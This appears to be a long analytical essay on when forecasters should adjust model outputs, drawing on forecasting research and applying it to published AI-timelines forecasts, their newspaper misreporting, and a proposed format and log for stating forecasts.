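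Part of the difference between raising and lowering forecasts comes from how errors are measured. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a mistaken increase can produce a much larger percentage error than a mistaken cut. But the manufacturers' planners also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast (34% of the time) than when they lowered one (28%). Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism.

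Larger adjustments were more reliable. Among the manufacturers, adjustments above the median size went in the right direction 74% of the time for increases and 79% for cuts, compared with 55% and 63% for smaller ones. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that planners make large changes only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if the changes go wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job.

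That explanation depends on planners finding out quickly when they are wrong. Nobody will know soon whether Lifland's 90th percentile of 2070 was wrong, so the size of a timelines adjustment is a much weaker sign that the forecaster has good information.

Fildes and Goodwin recommend making fewer small adjustments, taking particular care with increases, recording the reason for every change, and reviewing large errors. All four companies had trouble recording reasons. Three had software with a place for notes, but planners used it so haphazardly that they could not use the notes to explain their past adjustments.

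The working paper also tested some remedies on held-out data. Halving every adjustment, a simple guard against overreaction, reduced the manufacturers' mean error from 42.5% to 38.1% on forecasts that had been raised. On forecasts that had been lowered, it increased the mean error from 29.8% to 49.3%, although the median error fell slightly, so a few extreme cases probably caused most of the increase. Cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments did not generally improve accuracy either. Halving adjustments as a precaution can therefore reduce accuracy when the original adjustments are good, and a timelines forecaster has no track record to show whether theirs are.

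The retailer's poor results have a different explanation. Its planners often estimated how much stock they would need to avoid running out, which is higher than expected sales, and called that a forecast. Something similar can happen with timelines. A person who wants governments to prepare in good time may state an early date as a precaution, and a person who fears looking alarmist may state a late one. Either date could be sensible to state for some purpose, but would be a poor all-things-considered forecast.

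Later evidence is a little less favourable to the planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, which is the usual reason for letting them adjust forecasts. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

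Overrides can be worth allowing for reasons other than accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where merchants could override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. Allowing overrides raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with full automation, and better forecasts did not necessarily mean higher profits. Merchants may know which mistakes would be expensive even when they can't predict sales any better.

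### Weather forecasters and their models

Weather forecasters study numerical guidance, the output of computer models of the atmosphere, before issuing their own forecasts. Their probabilities are among the best calibrated in any profession. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the probabilities of rain given by Chicago forecasters closely matched how often it rained.

Weather forecasters add less when the models they work from are better. In a 2014 study, David Novak and colleagues at the US Weather Prediction Center found that the centre's forecasters had scored 20% to 40% better than two American models over two decades when predicting at least an inch of rain for the next day. Their advantage over the leading European model was 5% to 15%. They did not beat the best statistical forecasts, which combined many model runs and corrected them for known biases.

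The forecasters' temperature adjustments followed the same pattern as the manufacturers' sales adjustments. The gains were generally large when a forecaster adjusted the guidance by at least 8°F (4.4°C), presumably because only an obvious fault would justify such a large change.

AI timelines models look more like early weather models than today's corrected ensembles, so forecasters should have plenty of room to improve on them. But weather forecasters know from daily experience how their models tend to go wrong, for example that one runs too warm in a certain valley. Timelines forecasters know their models are crude but not which way they err, and the evidence on the direction of error in the AI Futures Project's first model has already reversed once.

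### Crowds and models in the pandemic

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers and researchers for weekly forecasts, given as probability distributions, from October 2020 to March 2021. They used a proper scoring rule to compare the crowd's combined forecast with a combination of other teams' models.

For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's penalty was 11% smaller than the models' for cases but 26% larger for deaths. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which computers can calculate better than people can estimate it. Case numbers depend more on how people and governments react, which is harder to put into equations. The crowd was overconfident about both cases and deaths. It also had a median of only six people per forecast, so the exact figures might not hold elsewhere.

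*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up conducted in the summer of 2021, found a smaller difference. The crowd performed about as well as the combined models on both cases and deaths, though the result depended on the scoring method. Participants could also adjust one of a model's inputs, the number of people each infected person would go on to infect, and use the model to calculate the resulting cases and deaths. This was about as accurate as forecasting directly for cases but less accurate for deaths, where participants could not see what their input implied or change the model's assumed death rate.

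Timelines forecasters who adjust an input should take the same precaution and check every result it affects. If someone shortens the doubling time of coding uplift because the Automated Coder's date seems too late, the change may also move SAR and TED-AI to dates they would not have chosen.

Other studies of epidemics have mixed results. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* that pooled human forecasts often beat computational models. *Chimeric forecasting* reports that an expert panel surveyed from February 2020, when there was little data to fit a model to, accurately predicted confirmed cases one week ahead and gave an early signal of how severe the disease was. That favours judgement when models are new, but a week is a very short horizon.

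Familiarity with the disease may matter more than the age of the model. Bosse and colleagues describe earlier work in which people predicted two American flu seasons better than models did, but did slightly worse than models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a virus rarely seen in the Americas before. People could compare each flu season with many earlier ones. Timelines forecasters have no earlier automation of AI research to compare with, so in this respect they are closer to the chikungunya case.

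Participants in all of these studies could consult models, so the results compare models with people who may have used them. Forecasters who read an AI timelines model before forecasting a date are in the same position.

### Losing faith in a formula

People may stop using a formula after they see it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. In one of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do from the information in their applications, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had seen them, even though the model had been more accurate than the participants.

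The participants seem to have tolerated errors in their own forecasts that they would not have tolerated in the model's. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report a related effect among managers, who react more strongly to errors when they believe the forecast came from an AI than when they believe it came from a traditional model, even if the two are equally accurate.

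In a second paper, from 2018, Dietvorst and his co-authors looked for a remedy. Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and could choose whether to use a model. About a third chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters did when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Almost as many chose it when the limit was two percentiles. People who could make changes also forecast more accurately on average, mainly because more of them chose the model.

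So a small adjustment can be worth allowing even if it adds no information, provided that people would otherwise ignore the model. Timelines forecasters justify their adjustments differently. Lifland and his colleagues adjust because they expect the result to be more accurate, and they hardly need persuading to use a model they built. The argument for allowing adjustments so that people use the model applies better to a policymaker who would otherwise dismiss it.

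After a surprise like November's, algorithm aversion might lead a reader to discard the AI Futures Project's model because it missed the speed-up at Anthropic. Participants in the experiments went wrong by looking at the algorithm's errors without comparing them with their own. In this case, people who had expected slower progress than the AI Futures Project's model did would have been further off.

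### Forecasts years and decades ahead

Weather and sales forecasts resolve within days or weeks. The longest record of expert forecasts over years comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began in the 1980s and collected tens of thousands of political and economic predictions from 284 experts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts as a group did worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Specialists were hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy had declined towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

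Individual forecasters in the 2022 AI tournament also failed to beat a rule that continued the past trend. But such a rule is hard to improve on in politics because most political variables barely change from year to year, whereas an AI milestone is almost by definition a break with the past.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes than for nuclear weapons as the forecast period lengthened.

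This is the most encouraging result for people who make long-range forecasts, because it suggests that expertise can still help when forecasting decades ahead. It also gives a reason to look at short-range results when choosing whom to believe. If the same pattern held for AI, the tournament's domain experts would deserve more weight on later dates than its superforecasters. But two topics are not much to generalise from, and nuclear weapons and borders were chosen because, unlike AI, they change slowly enough to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

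### Do timelines forecasters meet the conditions?

Timelines forecasters come closest to meeting the condition of having specific information. The 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues reviews experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts. Adjustments based on reliable news of a particular event, such as an upcoming sales promotion, tended to help. People without such news also made adjustments, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation, and these made their forecasts worse.

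In August 2026, Halstead had the helpful kind of information, about computing power and research taste, and it pointed to earlier dates. He still moved his Automated Coder forecast later because he gave more weight to general doubts. The research on sales and clinical prediction suggests giving the information more weight than the doubts.

Still, most of this research assumes that the formula deserves some trust. The formulas in Meehl's review had usually been validated on people whose outcomes were known, but there are no past Automated Coders against which to validate a timelines model, and its inputs are partly guesses. Grove's 136 studies therefore don't show that such a model must be better than the person who built it.

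A formula built from judgement can still be useful. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale combined 30 ratings, many of them highly subjective, and its weights were also chosen by judgement, guided by earlier research. Averaged over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff may have had the same impressions of each patient, but the scale combined them in the same way every time.

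A timelines model offers some of that benefit, because a forecaster's views about doubling times, research taste and computing power have to fit together in it. The superforecasters' separate answers in 2022 did not have to. But consistency helps most when the same rule applies to hundreds of patients, and the weights in the 1941 scale drew on studies of earlier patients. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a newer method in which an algorithm learns how much weight to give to human judgement. That method was more accurate than adjusting the algorithm's output afterwards, but it needs past results to learn from.

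Timelines forecasters do not meet the condition of quick feedback for the milestone itself. They do get quick feedback on related quantities such as revenue, benchmark scores and coding uplift. They can use it to spot a mistaken trend within months, but not to tell whether a 20-fold uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Feedback also helps little if people ignore it. In one experiment that Fildes and colleagues cite, participants kept making harmful adjustments while a display showed that the changes were reducing their accuracy and costing them money. In the sales data, after manufacturers adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, their next adjustment was also in the wrong direction a third of the time.

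It takes many cases to distinguish skill at adjusting from luck. Suppose a timelines forecaster moves the forecast in the right direction 74% of the time, as the manufacturers' planners did with their larger increases. The forecaster would need the results of about 30 independent adjustments to have about an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that this is better than tossing a coin. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time would need about 160. At three adjustments a year, each to a date for an unrelated milestone, the first forecaster would take ten years to make 30, and would then have to wait for the milestones to be reached.

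## How should a personal forecast be stated so that others can check it?

People can check a forecast only if they know exactly what the forecaster predicted. In January 2026 several newspapers misreported one of the most thoroughly documented forecasts of AI progress, partly because its most important numbers were not easy to find.

### How newspapers mixed up the dates

The AI Futures Project announced its new model on 31 December 2025. A week later the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of the Guardian's story, reported that Kokotajlo's group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. These dates mixed different statistics and different people's views:

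| Date | What it was |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Most likely year, from the *AI 2027* scenario |
| 2028 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI, April 2025 |
| 2031 | Lifland's median for AGI, April 2025 |
| Early 2030s for coding, 2034 for superintelligence | The new model's dates with every input at Lifland's median |
| December 2030 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI, January 2026 |
| January 2035 | Lifland's median for AGI, January 2026 |

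The model's date for superintelligence is more than six years later than the scenario's, but Lifland's own median moved back by three to four years, and Kokotajlo's by less. The AI Futures Project explains that its website showed Lifland's settings by default, and that four newspapers mistook the result for Kokotajlo's view. Some articles also implied that the group had been confident about 2027.

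The headlines also named the wrong milestone. The Irish Examiner article itself notes that the new forecast gives no date for the destruction of humanity. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had a similar subheading about a "doomsayer" rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End".

The group changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings, added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, and published a table with separate columns for the most likely year, the median and the date from median inputs. It also wrote to every publication. According to a comment by the AI Futures Project, only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was more than a year earlier than in January, so the reported delay was already out of date.

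The authors accept some of the blame, because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. They wrote in the scenario's first footnote that it depicted "something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat later. But in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one of them recalls that the footnote did not give Kokotajlo's median of 2028. His median had been 2027 when the group began writing, and by the time he changed it, the group thought it was too late to move the whole story by a year. In August 2026, Lifland still said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people could debate whether the scenario's "most likely" timeline meant the median or the mode.

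### The dispute over judgement in the 2025 model

A more technical dispute had begun in June 2025, when a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. Titotal's main objection was that the model had little empirical support.

In one version of the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The 10% was simply chosen, and at 5% the wait would be 90 months. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted the few available measurements, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

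*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) agrees that many curves fit the data, but still defends faster-than-exponential growth on the grounds that time horizons should eventually become infinite. That argument gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't support the 10% figure, which largely determines the date.

titotal also objected that the authors had used judgement where readers would expect a calculation. The more elaborate version of the model started from the date when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of that date, and Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

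The authors agreed that they should have explained this more clearly, but defended the practice. When titotal fitted a curve without assuming a maximum score, it levelled off at around 0.5, although human reference solutions score 1. The authors thought it made no sense to use a fit that contradicted something they knew. They were right, since the best AI had scored 1.13 by the end of 2025. titotal had used the low ceiling, without endorsing it, to show that early data are not enough to predict where such a curve will level off.

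The two sides disagreed most about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theory or data behind it. The group replied that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and that people cannot avoid the question. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to spend years at law school is in effect assuming it is far away. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third party's reply, praises titotal's technical work but says titotal states the philosophical conclusions much more confidently than the technical ones.

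The critique improved the model. Corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. They cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

One commenter argued that both sides were giving the model too much importance, because the people who built it already had their beliefs about AI and used it to check that those beliefs were not absurd. Kokotajlo replied that this was partly true. He had based the year 2027 on general arguments and a crude early version of the model, but later modelling helped push his median to 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland also changed his median for AGI in response to the model. He moved it from 2035 to 2032 in December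 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected the model.

The commenter was right that the model did not produce the forecast by itself, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model hardly mattered. As titotal pointed out, readers could not easily tell which numbers came from data and which from judgement. The authors were also right that removing the judgement would not have improved the forecast. They could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the fitted date, their own date and the reason for the difference.

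### Own impressions and deference

A forecaster's own impression is the probability they reach from the evidence and arguments they have examined themselves. Their all-things-considered forecast also takes account of what other people believe. It is usually the better guide to action, because other people may know things that the forecaster does not.

If people publish only forecasts that already take others' views into account, a group can count the same evidence several times. Suppose three people start at 50% for a milestone by 2030. Ana finds evidence that favours it by three to one, and moves to 75%. Ben has no evidence of his own but trusts Ana, so he also says 75%. Carla sees both forecasts and assumes that each rests on separate evidence, so she multiplies the odds by three twice, reaches nine to one, and says 90%. The group has only Ana's evidence, which supports 75%. If Ben had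 said that his own impression was still 50%, Carla would not have counted Ana's evidence twice.

Timelines forecasters defer to one another. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months for coding uplift, instead of the 3.5 months that Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. That choice alone moved the date in his hand calculation about six months later. An average of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

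Kokotajlo deferred to others when choosing an input, so even his model output is not purely his own impression. He disclosed this, so readers can undo it. Lifland's record for mid-2024 is less helpful. His median moved from 2038 to 2035, and he later wrote that he had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Nobody can now tell how much of the three-year shift came from new arguments rather than from the people around him.

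Some forecasters try to prevent such cascades by publishing numbers close to their own impression, before deferring to others. That protects the group, but doesn't tell readers which forecast the person would act on. It is better to publish both numbers and state how much deference changed the forecast, as with any other adjustment.

### A form of statement

A forecast that others can check should state a milestone with a test, the conditions under which the forecast applies, the model and its output, every adjustment, the final probabilities, and the observations that would change them. The table below fills in these items for the invented example whose adjusted probabilities were 24%, 41% and 68%, assuming that the milestone is an Automated Coder. Entries with three figures give values for the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035.

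| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Milestone | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Test | An outside evaluator with access to the company publishes this finding, and estimates when it became true. If no evaluator has reported within a year of a forecast date, a named judge decides |
| Conditions | No law or agreement halves the leading companies' computing power for training for six months or more. Chance that this holds until the end of 2030: 80% |
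| Model | Version 1.2, with the forecaster's own inputs; full simulation, run on 5 December 2026 |
| Model output | 30%, 50%, 80% |
| Adjustment for a possible shortage of training data | Later: −3, −4.5, −6 points |
| Adjustment for unknown errors | Later: −3, −4.5, −6 points |
| Adjustment for other people's views | None, so the final forecast is also the forecaster's own impression |
| Final forecast | 24%, 41%, 68% |
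| Percentiles | 10th: October 2027; 50th: August 2032; 90th: end of 2050 |
| What would change the 41% | If the gain from AI coding help less than doubles during 2027: 30%. If it grows more than tenfold: 47%. Otherwise: 42% |

The test is necessary because outsiders can't observe what a company would rather do. Without the threshold in the conditions, any small delay, including Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, would void the forecast. A forecaster should also give the probability that the conditions will hold. Otherwise someone could make bold forecasts under conditions they privately expect to fail, without ever being held accountable for them.

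The model's entry would have prevented most of the newspapers' mistakes, because it shows whose inputs the model used and whether the date comes from a full simulation or from median inputs.

The two adjustments split the 30% doubt about the model equally, so each has a weight of 15%. The model's forecast for 2030 is 50% and the alternative is 20%, so each adjustment lowers that year's probability by 0.15 × (50% − 20%), or 4.5 points. Forecasters often don't report this split. Even the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement, which explains Lifland's adjustments in unusual detail, gives one combined shift for unknown errors and data shortages. If data turns out to be plentiful, a reader cannot tell how much of the shift to remove.

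Finding the 90th percentile requires an extra assumption because the example's curves stop in 2035. If the model gives 96% by the end of 2050 and the alternative gives 76%, the weighted average is 90%, so the 90th percentile is the end of 2050. Forecasters who publish only a median don't need this assumption, but they also don't show how long they think the milestone could take if current trends fail.

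The last entry commits the forecaster in advance. It uses the method for updating a model's weight, with each forecast for 2030 left unchanged. The model gives a 4% chance to each of the two surprises, while the slower alternative gives 20% to slow growth and 1% to very fast growth. The overall chances are then 8.8% for slow growth, 3.1% for fast growth and 88.1% for neither. The average of the three revised forecasts, weighted by these chances, has to equal today's forecast:

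8.8% × 29.5% + 3.1% × 47.1% + 88.1% × 41.9% = 41%.

If the probabilities a forecaster plans to move to, weighted by how likely each move is, average 35%, the forecaster should already be saying 35%. Comparing this average with the current forecast also reveals forecasters who list only events that would confirm their view.

Kokotajlo has published something close to such a rule. In August 2026 he calculated that if events kept moving at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. Anyone who measures the pace can work out roughly how far this method would move his date. Other forecasters need different rules. Epoch AI distinguishes between forecasters who expect slow progress on benchmarks and those who doubt that benchmarks mean much, and a high benchmark score should move the first group much more.

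Few newspaper readers will study an eleven-row table, so the forecaster should also write one sentence for them. In January 2026 it could have been: "Kokotajlo now thinks AI is as likely as not to match top experts by the end of 2030; last April he thought the same about 2028." The sentence names the person, the milestone and the statistic, and keeps all three the same for both forecasts.

### Does so much detail give false precision?

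Nobody can know that the probability of an Automated Coder by 2030 is 41% rather than 44%, and forecasters may not even know which number they believe. In the comments on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster said their median for a superhuman coder was closer to Kokotajlo's. After looking at the numbers more carefully, they corrected this, saying they were close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and TED-AI, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

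Small errors of this kind barely change the expected Brier score. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is worse by (*p* − *q*)². Stating 45% when the right figure is 41% adds only 0.0016 to an expected score of about 0.24. A forecaster can therefore round the published figures to the nearest five percentage points without losing much accuracy, and keep the exact ones so that the arithmetic still works. To check how stable their views are, forecasters can answer the same question again a few weeks later without looking at their first answer, and publish the difference.

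A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested using words with agreed meanings, such as "likely" for a fixed range of probabilities. This would help people who dislike numbers, but it would not have prevented the confusion in January, because the newspapers mistook "2027" for a different statistic.

The form also makes uncertainty easier to see. In the example, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 23 years apart. Saying only that AI will automate coding "around 2032" leaves out that range and sounds more certain.

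A stronger form of the objection is that detail makes a guess look authoritative. Two adjustments of exactly 4.5 points look like measurements, although the forecaster guessed the weights and split them equally for lack of a better idea. titotal made a similar complaint about the simulations behind *AI 2027*. Forecasters can avoid this problem by labelling every number as measured, calculated or guessed. Both adjustments in the example would be labelled as guesses.

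### Keeping a log of adjustments

A forecaster who fills in the form every time can collect the adjustments in a log. Each entry needs the date, the question, the model's version and probability, the adjusted probability, and the reason for the adjustment. The forecaster adds the outcome later.

Forecasters who don't keep a log have to reconstruct their reasoning from memory. Lifland and Kokotajlo pieced together their past medians from old posts and forecasts on public websites. For some years they could find only a probability for one date, so they guessed a median from that. Lifland's biggest change in that history was from a median of 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. He wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he made it, though faster progress than he expected was probably a reason.

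To measure whether an adjustment helped, subtract the Brier score of the adjusted forecast from that of the model. With *M* for the model's probability, *P* for the adjusted one, and *o* for the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), the gain is

(*M* − *o*)² − (*P* − *o*)².

If the example's milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, cutting the forecast from 50% to 41% reduces its squared error from 0.25 to 0.168, a gain of 0.082. If the milestone has arrived, the cut increases the error by 0.098. A positive average gain over many entries means that the adjustments improved the forecasts.

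One entry shows very little, because luck matters far more than skill. Even if 41% is exactly right, the expected gain is only (0.50 − 0.41)², or 0.008, about a tenth of what the forecaster stands to win or lose on the outcome. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, the log needs roughly

*n* = 16*P*(1 − *P*) / (*M* − *P*)²

independent entries of the same kind. That is about 480 for cuts from 50% to 41%, but only 43 for cuts from 70% to 40%. Nobody will ever make 480 independent adjustments to AI milestones. Small adjustments to such forecasts are therefore almost impossible to test directly, and their authors can't claim that experience supports them.

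Forecasters can learn faster by also recording what each adjustment implies for the near future. Someone who moves their forecast for an Automated Coder later because of a data shortage presumably expects coding uplift to grow more slowly next year than the model predicts. They can record both predictions and score them within twelve months. Forecasting three dates also helps, because the 24% forecast for 2028 can be scored two years before the 41% forecast for 2030.

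The log should group entries by reason, so that the results for unknown errors stay separate from those for a named omission or for deference. The forecaster must log every adjustment before knowing its outcome. Lifland's favourable verdict on his first delay relied on a newer model, not an outcome, so that entry's outcome would have been blank in a log.

Several forecasters can combine their logs to get more entries, but this only helps if their questions differ. If ten people all move the predicted date of Automated Coder later, they will be right or wrong together.
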